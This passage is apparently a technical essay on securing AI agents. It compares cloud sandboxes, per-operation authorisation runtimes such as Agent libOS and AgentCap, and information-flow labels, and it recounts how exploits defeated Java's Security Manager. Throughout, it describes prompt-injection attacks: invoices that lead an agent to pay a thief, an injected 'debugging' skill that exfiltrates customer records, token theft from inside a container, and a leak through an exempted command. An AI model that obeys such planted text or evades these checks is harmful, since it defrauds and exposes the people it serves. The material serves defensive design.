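Red Hat also describes a shared alternative, in which one service runs the loop for many clients. This puts enforcement and audit records in one place, but a failure in the service affects every client, and the service has to pass on each caller's identity correctly. Red Hat compares such shared runtimes to application servers. It expects them to suit assistants that answer single requests before they suit agents that work for days.

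Much of the design is new. Red Hat rates the kernel restrictions and the microVM option as mature, but OpenShell, the supervisor software it names, is in alpha. Red Hat also warns that writing sandbox policies is complex when a company runs many agents.

### What cloud sandboxes leave to the customer

Amazon sells a similar arrangement. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* describes a dedicated microVM for each user session, with its own processor allocation, memory and files. After the session, the service destroys the microVM and clears its memory. AWS ends a session after 15 idle minutes or eight hours in total.

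Protection is much weaker inside the microVM. File permissions on persistent file systems have no effect because the agent is the only user. Any code in the session can obtain the credentials of the role the agent runs under. AWS also does not check which user a session belongs to. If a bank's software sent one teller's request to another teller's session, the second teller's data could leak even though the microVM worked as designed. AWS makes customers responsible for matching users to sessions, setting network rules and preventing prompt injection.

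A newer AWS option lets several agents in one session share a machine and its files so that they can work on the same task. Isolation then applies only between sessions, so a compromised agent can tamper with the work of the other agents in its session.

Google's managed service puts few conditions on the agent's code. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform runtime contract* requires a custom OS container to accept web requests on port 8080. Developers can use any language or framework and need not divide the agent into triggers, decisions and actions, as the Jakarta draft requires. This makes it easier to host existing agents, but the contract doesn't provide the platform with a description of the agent's steps, so the platform could not, for example, check that payment comes before shipping.

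### Start-up cost

Giving every session a fresh sandbox looks more practical than it once did. *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone* (Royal and Hockin, 2026) reports that Google's Kubernetes service can allocate 300 sandboxes a second in each cluster, and that 90% of allocations finish within 200 milliseconds. The sandboxes use gVisor and can block all network traffic that the customer has not allowed. Google's software prepares a pool of sandboxes in advance, so the 200 milliseconds does not include the time to build one. The customer pays to keep the pool ready, although suspended machines can refill it at lower cost.

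According to IT Brief, Google claims that using gVisor instead of a full guest operating system lowered the cost per agent by more than 30% in tests of its own product. Google also reports larger savings from moving idle agents to storage and releasing their memory. Agents spend much of their time waiting for people or events, so the cost of keeping them idle can matter more than the overhead of isolation.

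More separation made Anthropic's agents respond sooner. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (April 2026) describes a hosted service that at first put the harness, the session's records and the code that Claude wrote in one OS container. Every session had to wait for its container to start, even if it never ran any code. Anthropic then moved the harness out and had it request a container only when Claude needed one. The median wait for a response to begin fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by more than 90%.

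### A weakness inside an intact sandbox

The original design also had a security weakness. The OS container held both access tokens and the code that Claude generated, so an attacker could have obtained the tokens just by using prompt injection to make Claude read its own environment. The attacker could then have used them to start new sessions without the original restrictions. Anthropic describes this as a design fault and does not report an attack that used it.

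An attacker could have used the tokens without breaking out of the container, because the designers had put them inside it. Anthropic considered limiting the tokens' permissions but judged that this relied on guesses about what Claude could not do with a limited token. It chose instead to keep the tokens where code in the sandbox could not reach them.

OpenAI recommends the same division between harness and sandbox, and tells developers to design for attempts at prompt injection and data theft. In OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, the harness can keep audit logs, billing and human review outside the sandbox, while the sandbox runs commands and edits files. Quine and Red Hat's main pattern instead put the loop inside the boundary with the commands it runs, which also confines the effects of bugs in the harness. When the loop is outside, hostile code in the sandbox cannot easily alter the loop or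 its records, but the harness becomes a trusted program that reads whatever text the sandbox returns, so a parsing error of the kind found in OpenClaw would be on the trusted side.

### Proper and improper uses of a permitted service

The main objection to relying on isolation is that it does not stop an agent from misusing a service it is allowed to use. If the text of the bank's invoice leads the agent to pay a thief through the permitted payment service, the agent breaks no file or network rule. Stricter network rules do not solve this, because the agent needs the payment service to do its job. Data theft is hard to prevent for the same reason. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises customers to allow outgoing traffic only to approved addresses, but an approved address may belong to an email or file storage service that the agent can also use to send data to an outsider.

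Red Hat accepts the objection. Its blueprint sends tool calls through a gateway that checks the agent's identity and the tools assigned to it, without consulting the model or reading the prompt. The gateway can block tools the agent isn't allowed to use, but Red Hat acknowledges that it cannot stop the agent from misusing permitted ones. To prevent such misuse, Red Hat relies on network rules and on filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs. These filters have to recognise harmful instructions in ordinary text and can miss them.

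A stronger reply from supporters of isolation is that any check on individual payments needs isolation to be reliable. If the checker shared a process with a compromised agent runtime, hostile code might alter the checker or call the payment service without it. A sandbox can block every route to the payment service except the one through the checker. Similarly, AWS says the rules its gateway applies to incoming requests protect an agent only if callers cannot reach the runtime directly.

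That is a good argument for using isolation beneath other controls, and there seems to be no substitute for it when an agent runs its own code. But the bank still needs a way to determine which payments are proper. Red Hat lists human approval of high-risk actions among the problems for which products still need workable patterns.

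## The case for authorising every operation an agent requests

A payment to a thief can pass both an application server's role check and a sandbox's network rules. Some engineers therefore want the host to authorise each operation at the point where it accesses a resource, based on the values in the request as well as the name of the tool.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, compares the model to a program an operating system does not trust. It calls for a reference monitor, a trusted checker outside the model that examines every action before it happens and that the agent cannot bypass. The monitor refuses a forbidden action whether it results from an attacker's text, a mistake or a flaw in the model's training. The paper analyses eleven real attacks. In one, Claude Code needed a person's approval for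 many commands that could send data out, but its developers had mistakenly exempted one network command. A hidden instruction caused the agent to leak secrets through that command.

### What common frameworks check

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to build agents. All of them let a developer limit which tools an agent can use. By default, none checks whether the values in a call are permitted before the tool runs, though developers can add their own checks. In a test with a mock merchant system, LangChain changed the merchant's payout account to an attacker's because the request named a real tool and a well-formed account.

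Planted instructions can lead a model to request a forbidden operation. Mellafe Zuvic tested 27 models with planted instructions that presented a forbidden action as part of the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials and the 15 flagship models in 19%.

Mellafe Zuvic also built a checker, ScopeGate, that compares each call with lists and limits written by the operator. It refused all 48 bypass attempts in a prepared set. The same set had exposed a bug in an earlier prototype, which accepted a payment amount that was not a number because the limit check did not catch it.

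### What an agent can ask for and what it can affect

*Agent libOS* (Yingqi Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime for agents that change after deployment. Such an agent may activate a skill, write a new tool, start child agents or save its state as a template for later agents. Each change can give the model more operations to request. If the runtime permits every tool the model can see, each change can also give the agent more power.

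Zhang's principle is that an agent may change what it can request without changing what it may affect or where its information may go. The runtime keeps the list of tools shown to the model separate from the agent's authority. It checks that authority in the function that accesses the file, repository or remote service, so a tool the agent wrote itself goes through the same check as a built-in one.

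A process `p` is one running agent, which the runtime itself tracks. A request `r` from `p` must satisfy every condition in the admission rule.

```
admit(p, r) = live(p)
          and capability(p, r)
          and task_ceiling(p, r)
          and policy_or_human(p, r)
          and budget(p, r)
          and primitive(r)
```

| Condition | What must be true | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
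| Live process | the agent is still running | the teller has not cancelled the job |
| Capability | the agent holds a grant for this operation on this resource | it may call the payment service's transfer operation |
| Task ceiling | the operation is within the limits the host set for the task | this task may include payments |
| Policy or human approval | a fixed rule allows the operation or a person approves it | a supervisor approves the payee and the amount |
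| Budget | enough calls, data and time remain | the agent has not used up its calls |
| Concrete operation | the request maps to an operation with a defined form | it is a transfer, not a free-form command |

All six conditions must hold. Neither human approval nor a high ceiling can make up for a missing capability. A child agent's resource use also counts against its parent's budget, so an agent cannot exceed its limits by starting other agents.

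Approval covers a specific operation. The runtime shows a person a preview, then rechecks the agent, the resource, the arguments and the task's limits after the person agrees. An agent therefore cannot obtain approval for one payee and then pay another.

The ceiling restricts an agent only if the host has written one. Even then, if the host omits the field for outside effects, the ceiling does not restrict them, whereas an empty list forbids them all. EJB methods carry a similar risk because they are open by default. In Agent libOS the agent still needs a capability, so the omission removes only one safeguard.

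### Where information may flow

An agent allowed to both read customer records and send email could leak the records, so Agent libOS has a separate rule for information.

The rule uses information-flow control, in which software labels data and keeps the labels attached as the data moves. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), the labels record who may see the data and which sources influenced it. After an agent fetches a page from an unknown website, the agent's later work counts as influenced by that site. Agent libOS also combines labels cautiously, giving a text made from several sources the highest sensitivity and the lowest integrity, or trustworthiness, among them.

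Before data leaves, the runtime checks three things.

- The data's sources and labels match the runtime's own records.
- The destination has clearance for data this sensitive, or a person has released this exact data to it.
- The data's integrity meets the minimum for the operation.

The host keeps the register of destinations, so the model cannot mark an address as trusted. When a person approves the release of a text, the approval applies once and leaves the labels unchanged. It also cannot waive the integrity requirement, because agreeing to disclose a text does not make its sources reliable.

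The runtime keeps records of requests, approvals and results, but never treats them as authority to act. If it accepted a record of a supervisor approving a payment last week as permission, the agent could use that record to make the payment again. After a crash, a record that a payment was about to start does not allow the runtime to send it again.

### An injected instruction, step by step

Suppose a supplier's file contains an instruction to activate a "debugging" skill and send the bank's customer records to an outside service. Zhang motivates the design with a similar example. The following checks apply.

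1. Reading the file. The agent needs a capability for the file, and the read must fit the task's ceiling and budget. It passes because reading invoices is part of the job. The contents carry a low-integrity label if the bank treats suppliers' files as untrusted. No check removes the instruction, and the model may begin to follow it.
2. Activating the skill. The agent needs permission to load this skill. If it has permission, the model sees new instructions and tools, but the agent's authority over the bank's data and services stays the same.
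3. Reading the records. A tool from the skill asks for customer records. If the agent may read only invoices, the capability or ceiling check refuses the request. If the bank gave the agent access to customer records for its work, the read succeeds and the agent's data now carries a high-sensitivity label.
4. Sending the records. For remote calls, the model can choose only among services that the host has registered, and the agent needs a capability for the one it chooses. The task's ceiling must also allow the call. If all this is in place, the information-flow rule still applies. A destination without an entry in the trust register may receive only data of normal sensitivity, so the runtime refuses to send the records. For a destination that may receive sensitive data with approval, a person must release exactly these records.
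5. Trying again. The model may repeat the request or try another tool. The runtime logs each refusal, and further attempts can use up the budget, but none of this adds to the agent's authority.

The attack could still succeed if the bank had labelled the records as ordinary data or if a hurried employee approved the release.

### How Zhang tested the design

Zhang first ran 33 scripted tasks that covered files, skills, child agents, remote services and other parts of the runtime. All 33 tasks succeeded and passed their safety checks. All 119 effects were authorised, and the runtime refused none of the 119 permitted attempts. A simple wrapper that called tools directly passed the safety checks on only 13 tasks, and 20 of its 29 effects were unauthorised. Adding a confirmation step did not raise the number of safe tasks.

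Zhang also removed parts of the full design one at a time. Removing the separation between agents' stored data led to two unauthorised effects, and removing the limits on the authority that child agents inherit led to one. Removing approval at the point of the operation led to none, so these tasks do not show what that step adds to security.

A further 42 runs used a real model. In 12 of them, agents maintained a code repository, issued a refund through a web portal, reconciled conflicting sources or analysed data. The refund and research tasks included injected instructions. All 12 runs were safe and met their goals.

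The other 30 runs compared agents that loaded tools through skills with agents that saw every tool from the start. Both groups reached the right final state in all 15 of their runs. Loading tools through skills used about a third fewer prompt tokens but almost twice as many model calls. This comparison concerns convenience and cost more than security.

Zhang calls the results descriptive, meaning they report what happened in these tests and do not estimate how often agents would fail elsewhere. The scripted tasks test the runtime's checks but not a model's judgement. The live runs used one model configuration and a small, fixed set of tasks. Even a system that failed one run in five would pass 12 in a row about 7% of the time.

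### Tests with standard attacks

Zhang did not use the standard benchmarks for prompt injection. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) tests a related design on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 949 attacked tasks. Its checker issues a signed capability for each call. In the paper's example policy, a capability to send money lasts 30 seconds and works once. The checker also traces where sensitive values came from, and rejects a payment if the payee's details appear only in untrusted text.

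With authorisation, the share of successful attacks fell from 45.6% to 5.1% for GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero for GPT-5.4. The share of ordinary tasks the agents completed also fell, by 3.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 7.2 for GPT-5.4. Each authorisation step took less than 0.2 milliseconds. Some of the attacks that still succeeded were meant to elicit a misleading answer rather than an action, and the others used values or data fields that the policy did not cover.

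This is better evidence that such checks stop attacks, but the test conditions favoured the checks. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote each AgentDojo policy by hand from descriptions of the tools and the users' tasks, whereas a bank would not know every teller's request in advance.

The origin check would also block some legitimate payments. If the teller says only "pay this invoice", the account number comes from an untrusted file, so the checker would refuse it whether it was genuine or false. The bank could treat its own supplier register as a trusted source, but the payment would then be only as safe as the register.

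### Agentao's simpler version

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) also separates what the model proposes from what the host authorises. It describes a runtime that developers can embed in other programs, mainly for work on a user's own machine. Registering a tool makes it visible to the model, but the runtime decides separately whether to allow each call, ask a person or refuse. The host chooses a general mode, such as read-only access or permission to change files in one project, and can add its own rules.

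The runtime first refuses calls it always treats as unsafe. In read-only mode, it then refuses any tool not marked read-only. Next it applies the restrictions for the current run, the host's rules and the mode's rules, stopping at the first match. If nothing matches, the call goes ahead unless the tool's own settings require asking a person first. Agent libOS has the opposite default, because a request without a capability fails.

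Agentao therefore relies heavily on accurate tool descriptions, which Jin and colleagues acknowledge may be incomplete or manipulated. A harmful tool marked as read-only could pass the read-only check. *ToolFence* (2026) reduces this risk by having the host keep its own reviewed list of tools, separate from the catalogue that the agent sees. A false description in the catalogue might still mislead the model, but it cannot give the agent a new capability.

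One of Agentao's examples also weakens the separation between proposal and authorisation. It lets an agent send a reply to a customer automatically if the request gives a confidence of at least 0.9, but the model supplies that number, and a customer's message could lead the model to produce a high one. Mellafe Zuvic warns against letting the model provide both the action and the fact that authorises it.

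Jin and colleagues say that Agentao offers no formal guarantee of safety. It depends on correct policies, tool descriptions, host software and operating system protections. The paper presents three worked examples but no quantitative evaluation, so there is no measure of how many attacks Agentao stops or how much useful work it prevents.

### What the checks cost

Zhang sets out several things that Agent libOS does not do.

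- It does not stop hostile text from changing the model's plans, so an agent can still do harm within its permissions.
- It does not provide a sandbox as strong as one enforced by the kernel.
- It does not reverse outside effects, such as a payment that has gone through.
- It does not control what a permitted recipient does with data.
- It does not protect its records from an administrator with direct access to the database.

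The design also requires trust in the people who approve requests and in a lot of software, including the runtime's managers, the Python interpreter, the database, the operating system and the software that connects to each service. A serious fault in any one of these could defeat the checks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends keeping the trusted part of the system small and warns that people may approve requests they do not understand. Agent libOS runs in an ordinary Python process, and Zhang advises companies that need stronger isolation to put native programs and trusted add-ons in OS containers or microVMs.

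Each operation that reaches an outside service also needs a contract. In Agent libOS, the contract specifies the authority the operation requires, the direction data moves, the minimum integrity and how to recover from a failure. The contracts in *APPA* (2026) list the labels a result should carry, the tool's effects and the conditions for using it. *APPA* allows companies to start with partial labels, provided the checks are at least as strict as they would be with complete ones.

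A contract can take a lot of work to write for a program like Git, the version-control system, because some of Git's options and settings can run other programs or change where data goes. Zhang replaced free-form Git commands with a fixed set of operations, turned off several features that could run outside code, and made the runtime recheck the repository on every call. Agents cannot use these operations to copy a new repository or change a repository's settings. But an agent with separate permission to run a general-purpose interpreter can still start Git with all the user's authority, so a company would have to withhold such tools or sandbox them.

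As agents combine and share data, more of their work is labelled sensitive and the checks block more of it. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this spread, known as label creep, in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. In their simulations, linking agents directly and giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents each reduced label creep, but no arrangement prevented it entirely. They concluded that companies also need controlled ways to lower labels.

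Agent libOS instead keeps labels high and asks people to approve each release, which may interrupt them often. *Sightline* (2026) tries to identify which inputs affected each tool call. In one test it removed half of the unnecessary labels but missed real flows in 3.9% of episodes, so reducing interruptions this way can leave some real flows unlabelled.

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) proves that, even with accurate labels and contracts, a checker that ignores the content and size of messages cannot prevent leaks through a permitted destination that outsiders can see. The checker must treat a harmless message and a secret one alike if they have the same sender, purpose, labels and destination. In the paper's code-review example, an agent with permission to post public comments could reveal an undisclosed security flaw. A filter that read outgoing messages stopped every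 leak in the paper's tests, but it also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks.

Mistakes in the policy can matter more than faults in the checker. With a narrow grant, Tran-Truong and colleagues stopped all 45 attacks in one set. When they added one outside destination for convenience, 30 of the 45 succeeded, even though the checker enforced the new policy correctly.

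## Can permission checks inside one process contain hostile code?

Agent libOS runs its permission checks in an ordinary Python process, so hostile code inside that process might alter or bypass them. Java's designers knowingly accepted this risk when they included the Security Manager in the first version. Its permission checks were meant to let hostile code run safely in the same process as the checks themselves. Java kept the Security Manager for more than 25 years, and attackers and researchers studied it closely, so it is the longest test of whether such checks can work.

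*JEP 411* (Mullan, 2021), OpenJDK's proposal to withdraw the Security Manager, describes how that mechanism developed. At first it protected people whose browsers downloaded small Java programs, called applets, from websites. It kept applets away from resources such as the user's files but let programs already on the computer do anything. This division became too crude as Java's library grew to cover databases and remote calls, so the developers changed the default in Java 1.2. Code then started without permissions, and users granted specific permissions to individual programs, such as permission to read files in one directory. The developers hoped to contain malicious code and to limit the damage when an attacker exploited a flaw in legitimate code.

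### How stack inspection works

When one method calls another, the Java virtual machine adds a record, called a frame, to the call stack. The frame stays there until the called method finishes, so the stack shows which calls led to the current operation. Stack inspection allows an operation only if all the code on the stack has permission for it.

Suppose the bank installs another company's add-on for formatting account statements, and the bank's policy does not let the add-on read files. The add-on calls a method in Java's library to load a document, and that method calls another to open the file. The stack then has three frames.

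| Frame | Code | May it read files? |
|---|---|---|
| Newest | Java's file-opening method | yes |
| Middle | Java's document-loading method | yes |
| Oldest | the statement add-on | no |

Before opening the file, the newest method calls the Security Manager, which checks the frames from newest to oldest. The two library methods have permission to read files but the add-on does not, so the Security Manager blocks the read by throwing an exception. If it had checked only the newest method, the add-on could have used the library as a confused deputy to read the file.

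This rule would also block some harmless requests. *JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley), OpenJDK's later proposal to permanently disable the Security Manager, gives the example of a program that looks up the local time. Java's library has to read its time-zone file to answer, but a program without permission to read files should still be able to get the time.

The library handles this with a privileged block, which lets trusted code act for callers that lack the permission. The Security Manager checks the frames from the newest back to the method that opened the block and ignores everything older. If the middle frame is a clock method that has opened a privileged block, the check never reaches the add-on. The method that opens the block must hold the permission, so the add-on can't gain it by opening a block itself.

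Vouching is safe here because the library chooses the file and returns only the time. If the clock method let its caller name the file, the add-on could read files the bank had barred it from reading, and the check would still pass. The protection therefore depends on the judgement of whoever wrote each privileged block.

### A stack check as a proof

Early critics considered stack inspection ad hoc and too dependent on the details of Java. Wallach and Felten responded in *Understanding Java Stack Inspection* (1998) by translating stack inspection into an existing access-control logic. In this logic, `Ok(T)` means the system should allow access to a resource `T`. The check succeeds if `Ok(T)` follows from a set of statements `E`, which has three parts.

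```
E = Φ ∪ A ∪ B

Φ   who signed the code that each frame is running
A   which signers may use which resources
B   what the current frame has authorised or heard from its callers
```

When the clock method opens its privileged block, it adds `Ok(file)` to its own statements. It then calls the file-opening method, whose frame receives the statement "the clock method says `Ok(file)`". The policy in `A` gives the clock method authority over the file, so `Ok(file)` follows and the read goes ahead.

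Without a privileged block, the file-opening method receives the longer statement "the document loader says that the add-on says `Ok(file)`". Every frame named in it needs authority over the file. The add-on has none, so no proof exists and the check fails.

Wallach and Felten proved that this procedure always finishes, that it gives the same answers as stack inspection, and that a proof exists whenever it allows access. They only conjectured that it finds every proof. If the conjecture is false, the system may refuse some legitimate requests, but it never grants an improper one.

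The result covers only the decision procedure, not the rest of Java. It assumes that the library runs the check before every dangerous operation, that code cannot forge references to objects or reach another module's private data, and that the clock method is right to treat the file as safe to read. Later attacks exploited failures of these assumptions far more than any error in the logic.

### How attackers got around the checks

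*An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation* (Holzinger, Triller and colleagues, 2016) collected 87 published exploits and reduced each to the code it needed. After duplicates and exploits that did not work were removed, 61 remained. Of these, 56 bypassed Java's security entirely, three disclosed information and two made a system unavailable. The results matter for servers as well as browsers, because application servers also used Java's sandbox to keep hosted applications apart.

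The study identified nine recurring weaknesses. An exploit could use several of them, so the counts add up to more than 61.

| Weakness | What went wrong | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted classes | untrusted code used internal classes that Java reserves for itself | 32 |
| Class loading | untrusted code loaded classes that should have been out of its reach | 31 |
| Privileged classes | untrusted code created a new class with every permission | 31 |
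| Reflection | Java's tools for inspecting programs exposed private methods and data | 28 |
| Confused deputies | a trusted class made a call on behalf of untrusted code | 22 |
| Caller sensitivity | a method behaved differently, or skipped a check, depending on its immediate caller | 22 |
| Method handles | a newer way of referring to methods gave access to hidden ones | 21 |
| Serialization and type confusion | rebuilt or wrongly typed objects broke the rules on private data | 9 |
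| Privileged code execution | the attacker's code ran in a way that passed any permission check | 7 |

Most of these attacks bypassed stack inspection. Java protected its restricted classes mainly by keeping untrusted code from obtaining them. Code that obtained one could use it without further checks, so a single leak was enough for an attack. The number of restricted packages grew from four in the first release of Java 7 to 47 in the version of Java 8 current at the time of the study, which gave developers more places to guard.

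Three exploits revealed a limit of stack inspection itself. They got trusted code to carry out the attacker's instructions while the attacker's code was not on the stack, so every frame was trusted and the check passed. A stack lists the callers of an operation but does not record whose data determined what the operation would do. Researchers had proposed wider checks that also consider code that has already finished, or that identify the code responsible for the operation.

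Vendors' patches often blocked one way to exploit a flaw without fixing the flaw itself. One Java 7 exploit still worked, with minor changes, on a much later release of Java 8.

Of the 87 original exploits, 52 came from one security research company, so the proportions do not show how often criminals used each weakness. But 56 working bypasses across so many parts of Java are strong evidence that the barrier did not reliably contain hostile code.

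### Privileges that no one declared

Some of the failures came from shortcuts in the implementation. *Hardening Java's Access Control by Abolishing Implicit Privilege Elevation* (Holzinger, Hermann and colleagues, 2017) studies these shortcuts in detail. Inspecting a whole stack takes time, so some library methods skipped the inspection if their immediate caller met a condition such as belonging to Java's own library. That caller gained extra privileges without opening a privileged block, and its developer often didn't know.

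Such a shortcut makes routine maintenance dangerous. Suppose a library developer adds a convenience method that only passes a file name to a method with a shortcut. The new method contains no security code and looks harmless, but it is now the immediate caller. Because it belongs to the library, the permission check no longer runs for anyone who uses it, which makes the new method a confused deputy. One of Java's shortcuts relied on the exact number of frames on the stack, and a comment in the code warned developers not to reorganise it.

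Holzinger and colleagues found shortcuts in 35 methods and removed them from 32. To keep existing programs working, they put explicit privileged blocks around the library's own calls to these methods. Because 1,399 calls needed the change, they automated most of the work. On 12 benchmark programs, the altered version was at most 1% slower, which they attributed mostly to normal variation. A privileged block also ends the inspection early, so the altered version did about as little work as the original.

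The change blocked four known attacks and made it harder to create new confused deputies by accident. It did not repair flawed methods that already called the sensitive methods directly, because it added privileged blocks to the flawed methods too. A person still had to decide which of the calls should be privileged.

The 2016 exploits also suggest that declared privileges are easier to control. Only four of them abused code that raised its privileges explicitly, while more than 20 used confused deputies that gained privileges implicitly. Part of Java's poor record therefore comes from departures from stack inspection. The researchers reported their findings to Oracle, whose security team was considering the change for a future version. Four years later, OpenJDK proposed to withdraw the whole mechanism.

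### Why OpenJDK withdrew the Security Manager

OpenJDK's developers disabled the Security Manager partly because of the work needed to maintain it. According to Mullan and Buckley, more than 1,000 methods in Java's library had to check permissions, and more than 1,200 had to raise their privileges so that ordinary calls would still work. The developers reviewed every change to these methods and had to design each new feature with the permission model in mind. They expected to delete over 50,000 lines of code, including tests, once the Security Manager was disabled.

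Few applications benefited from this work. Java's Security Manager was off by default, and Mullan gives several reasons why developers seldom turned it on.

The Security Manager blocked every sensitive operation that the policy did not list, and the policy language had no way to allow everything except reading files. A developer who only wanted to limit which directory a program could read from therefore also had to grant permission for every other sensitive operation the program performed, such as writing files.

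Stack inspection made the permission lists longer. If a library needed a permission, the application calling it usually needed it too, even if the application's own code never used it. The library's developer could avoid this with a privileged block, but few developers wanted to learn how to write one safely. The checks could also slow programs down.

The easiest solution was to grant every permission. Mullan and Buckley write that most of the few applications that enabled the Security Manager did this, which removed the benefit. They base this on their experience and do not cite a survey. They take the muted response to warnings about the Security Manager's removal as a sign that few developers used it.

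The threats had also changed. In 2018 Oracle removed the browser plugin that ran applets, so Java no longer had to contain programs that websites delivered as applets. Mullan says the Security Manager could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous software issues that industry leaders identified in 2020. Many attacks now involve malicious data that trusted code mishandles, for example by failing to validate it. A permission check may limit the damage, but it does not correct the mishandling. It also cannot stop attacks based on speculative execution.

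OpenJDK began issuing warnings about the Security Manager in Java 17, released in 2021. Inside Java's *JEP targeted to JDK 24* announced in November 2024 that JDK 24 would permanently disable it. Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled* explains that a program will not start on this version if someone tries to enable the Security Manager at start-up. The interfaces remain for compatibility, but Oracle plans to remove them too. Jakarta EE has dropped its requirement that applications support the Security Manager, and the Tomcat web server has removed its support.

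Microsoft reached a similar decision about .NET. Its code access security also inspected the call stack and gave different permissions to different code in one process. When Microsoft overhauled the policy system, Dai (2009) called it "powerful but difficult to use and even more difficult to get right" in *Exploring the .NET Framework 4 Security Model*. *SYSLIB0003* now describes code access security as an unsupported legacy technology that receives no security fixes, and most of its programming interfaces have been obsolete since .NET 5. *Code Access Security Policy Compatibility and Migration* warns developers not to rely on it as a security boundary for partially trusted code.

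The two platforms used much the same model, so they are not fully independent tests. But .NET had its own developers and policy system, and its users had the same trouble writing correct policies.

### What the removal gave up

Some Java developers opposed the withdrawal. In *Why JEP 411 Will Have a Negative Impact on Java Security*, Firmstone argues that nearly every Java program includes third-party libraries, and that these should have only the permissions they need. Without the Security Manager, a library runs with the full permissions of its process, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in the library can do anything the process may do.

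Firmstone concedes much of OpenJDK's case. He agrees that developers find policy files hard to write, that the built-in policy software is slow, and that attackers broke the original sandbox through serialization and XML processing. But he thinks better tools can solve the practical problems, and he offers two. One records the permissions a program uses and writes them into a policy, and the other replaces the slow software. With the recording tool, the developer still has to run all the program's functions and then remove permissions that a library used but should not have.

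The best practical evidence that permission checks can contain hostile code comes from Elasticsearch, a search program that shipped with its own Security Manager policy. In December 2021, a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library, let attackers run their own code on many servers. Elastic's *Apache Log4j2 Remote Code Execution (RCE) Vulnerability* (2021) reported that the Security Manager protected supported versions of Elasticsearch on recent versions of Java from both remote code execution and information leakage.

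Log4j was a trusted library with a serious flaw, the kind of local problem that Mullan considered almost impossible to address with the Security Manager. The checks worked because Elasticsearch's developers had written a policy for one program that they knew well. This is some evidence that permission checks can limit the damage from trusted code, but much weaker evidence that they can contain a hostile program that can search the whole Java library for a way to bypass them.

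OpenJDK answers the critics by proposing to restrict the whole process from outside, with containers, virtual machines or operating system controls. Mullan and Buckley argue that these are widely used and easier to learn, and can also stop a program from sending data over the network. They expected the time saved on maintenance to go towards direct defences against malicious data, such as filters for deserialization.

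An outside boundary does not fully replace what Firmstone wants, because it applies the same rules to a program and all its libraries. A search program has to read its own index, so a compromised logging library in the same process could read it too. Splitting the program into several processes would help, but that is a larger change than writing a policy.

In Elasticsearch 9.0, Elastic replaced the Security Manager with its own in-process checks, called Entitlements, to retain a similar level of protection. A contributor to *EntitlementBootstrap failure preventing startup*, a thread on Elastic's forum, explains that Entitlements changes the running Java library to add checks to sensitive methods. The thread began because this step had failed and stopped a server from starting. Elastic has thus taken on some of the maintenance that OpenJDK gave up, though only for one product.

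### Agent runtimes that share a process with their checks

Several agent runtimes now put checks in the same process as the code they control. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares runtimes and security tools using their public documentation and source code as of May 2026.

| System | What shares a process | Weakness reported |
|---|---|---|
| AIOS | the server and the agents that users submit to it | agents can bypass the official interface and reach internal functions |
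| OpenFang | the runtime and the agents it hosts | hosted agents must pass the checks, but the checks do not cover what outside agents do |
| SmythOS | the runtime library and the application using it | code that reaches the object behind a checked interface can avoid the check |
| Letta | by default, the server and the tools that agents run | tools have no isolation unless the operator chooses a sandbox |
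| Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit | the policy engine and the agent | code in the process could change the policy or call tools directly |

These conditions closely resemble the ones Java's attackers exploited. Hostile code in an AIOS agent shares memory with the software that should restrain it. Python and JavaScript also let code inspect and change much of the program around it, a feature that caused many of Java's problems.

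Two of the runtimes add a barrier inside the process. SmythOS runs user-supplied code in a restricted form of JavaScript, and OpenFang can run modules in WebAssembly, a format for portable programs, with limits on instructions and time. A WebAssembly module can call only the outside functions that its host supplies. The host may therefore have far fewer calls to guard than Java's library did, so Java's record is weaker evidence against this design. Speculative execution remains a danger because the module still shares a process with its host.

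Some developers already warn against relying on in-process protection. Zou and colleagues note that smolagents, a library for building agents, includes a tool that runs Python code locally. The library's documentation says the tool is not a security sandbox and recommends external isolation for untrusted code.

The comparison has limits because Zou and colleagues assigned the ratings themselves and were comparing other systems with their own. They also describe how code could avoid the checks but do not report attacks on these runtimes. A company that runs only its own reviewed agents faces less danger from a shared process than one that accepts agents or skills from strangers.

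AgentKernel would put a mandatory layer between an agent and its model, tools and storage. Zou and colleagues say that companies could run this layer as a separate service or embed it in the agent's program, and that the agent could not bypass it in either case because the agent would have no other credentials or connections. That claim is harder to accept for the embedded version, because hostile code sharing memory with the layer might change its rules or take its credentials. Zou and colleagues raise the same objection to Microsoft's toolkit.

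### When the model can only send requests

All the exploits in the Java studies started with hostile code running inside the process. The code could create objects, load classes and start threads, and a bug in any of these features might let it disable the Security Manager. A language model can't do these things unless its runtime lets it.

Suppose the bank's agent can only send requests to a checker in another process, and only the checker holds the credentials for the payment service. An instruction injected into an invoice can make the model request a false payment, but the model cannot alter the checker's memory or load code into it. Java's Security Manager did not use this arrangement, so its failure does not show that a separate checker must fail too.

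Experience with Java applies directly if the runtime executes model-written programs or loads a stranger's skill in the process that holds the checks. An attacker could then use hostile text to get hostile code into that process, and the code could look for flaws as an applet could.

Many agents fall between these cases. Their checks run in the same process as the rest of the runtime, but their developers wrote all the tools and the model cannot run code. The process starts with only trusted code in it, as Elasticsearch's did, and the checks may help limit mistakes. But a flaw in the runtime, like those found in OpenClaw, might let an attacker use hostile text to take control of the process.

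Moving the checker to another process would not solve all of Java's problems. When an invoice leads the bank's agent to pay a thief, every frame on the call stack belongs to trusted code: the runtime, the payment tool and the library that contacts the bank. The invoice is data, so it does not appear on the stack. A check based only on who is calling would approve the payment, whichever process the check ran in. Agent libOS tries to solve this by labelling data with its source, which stack inspection never did.

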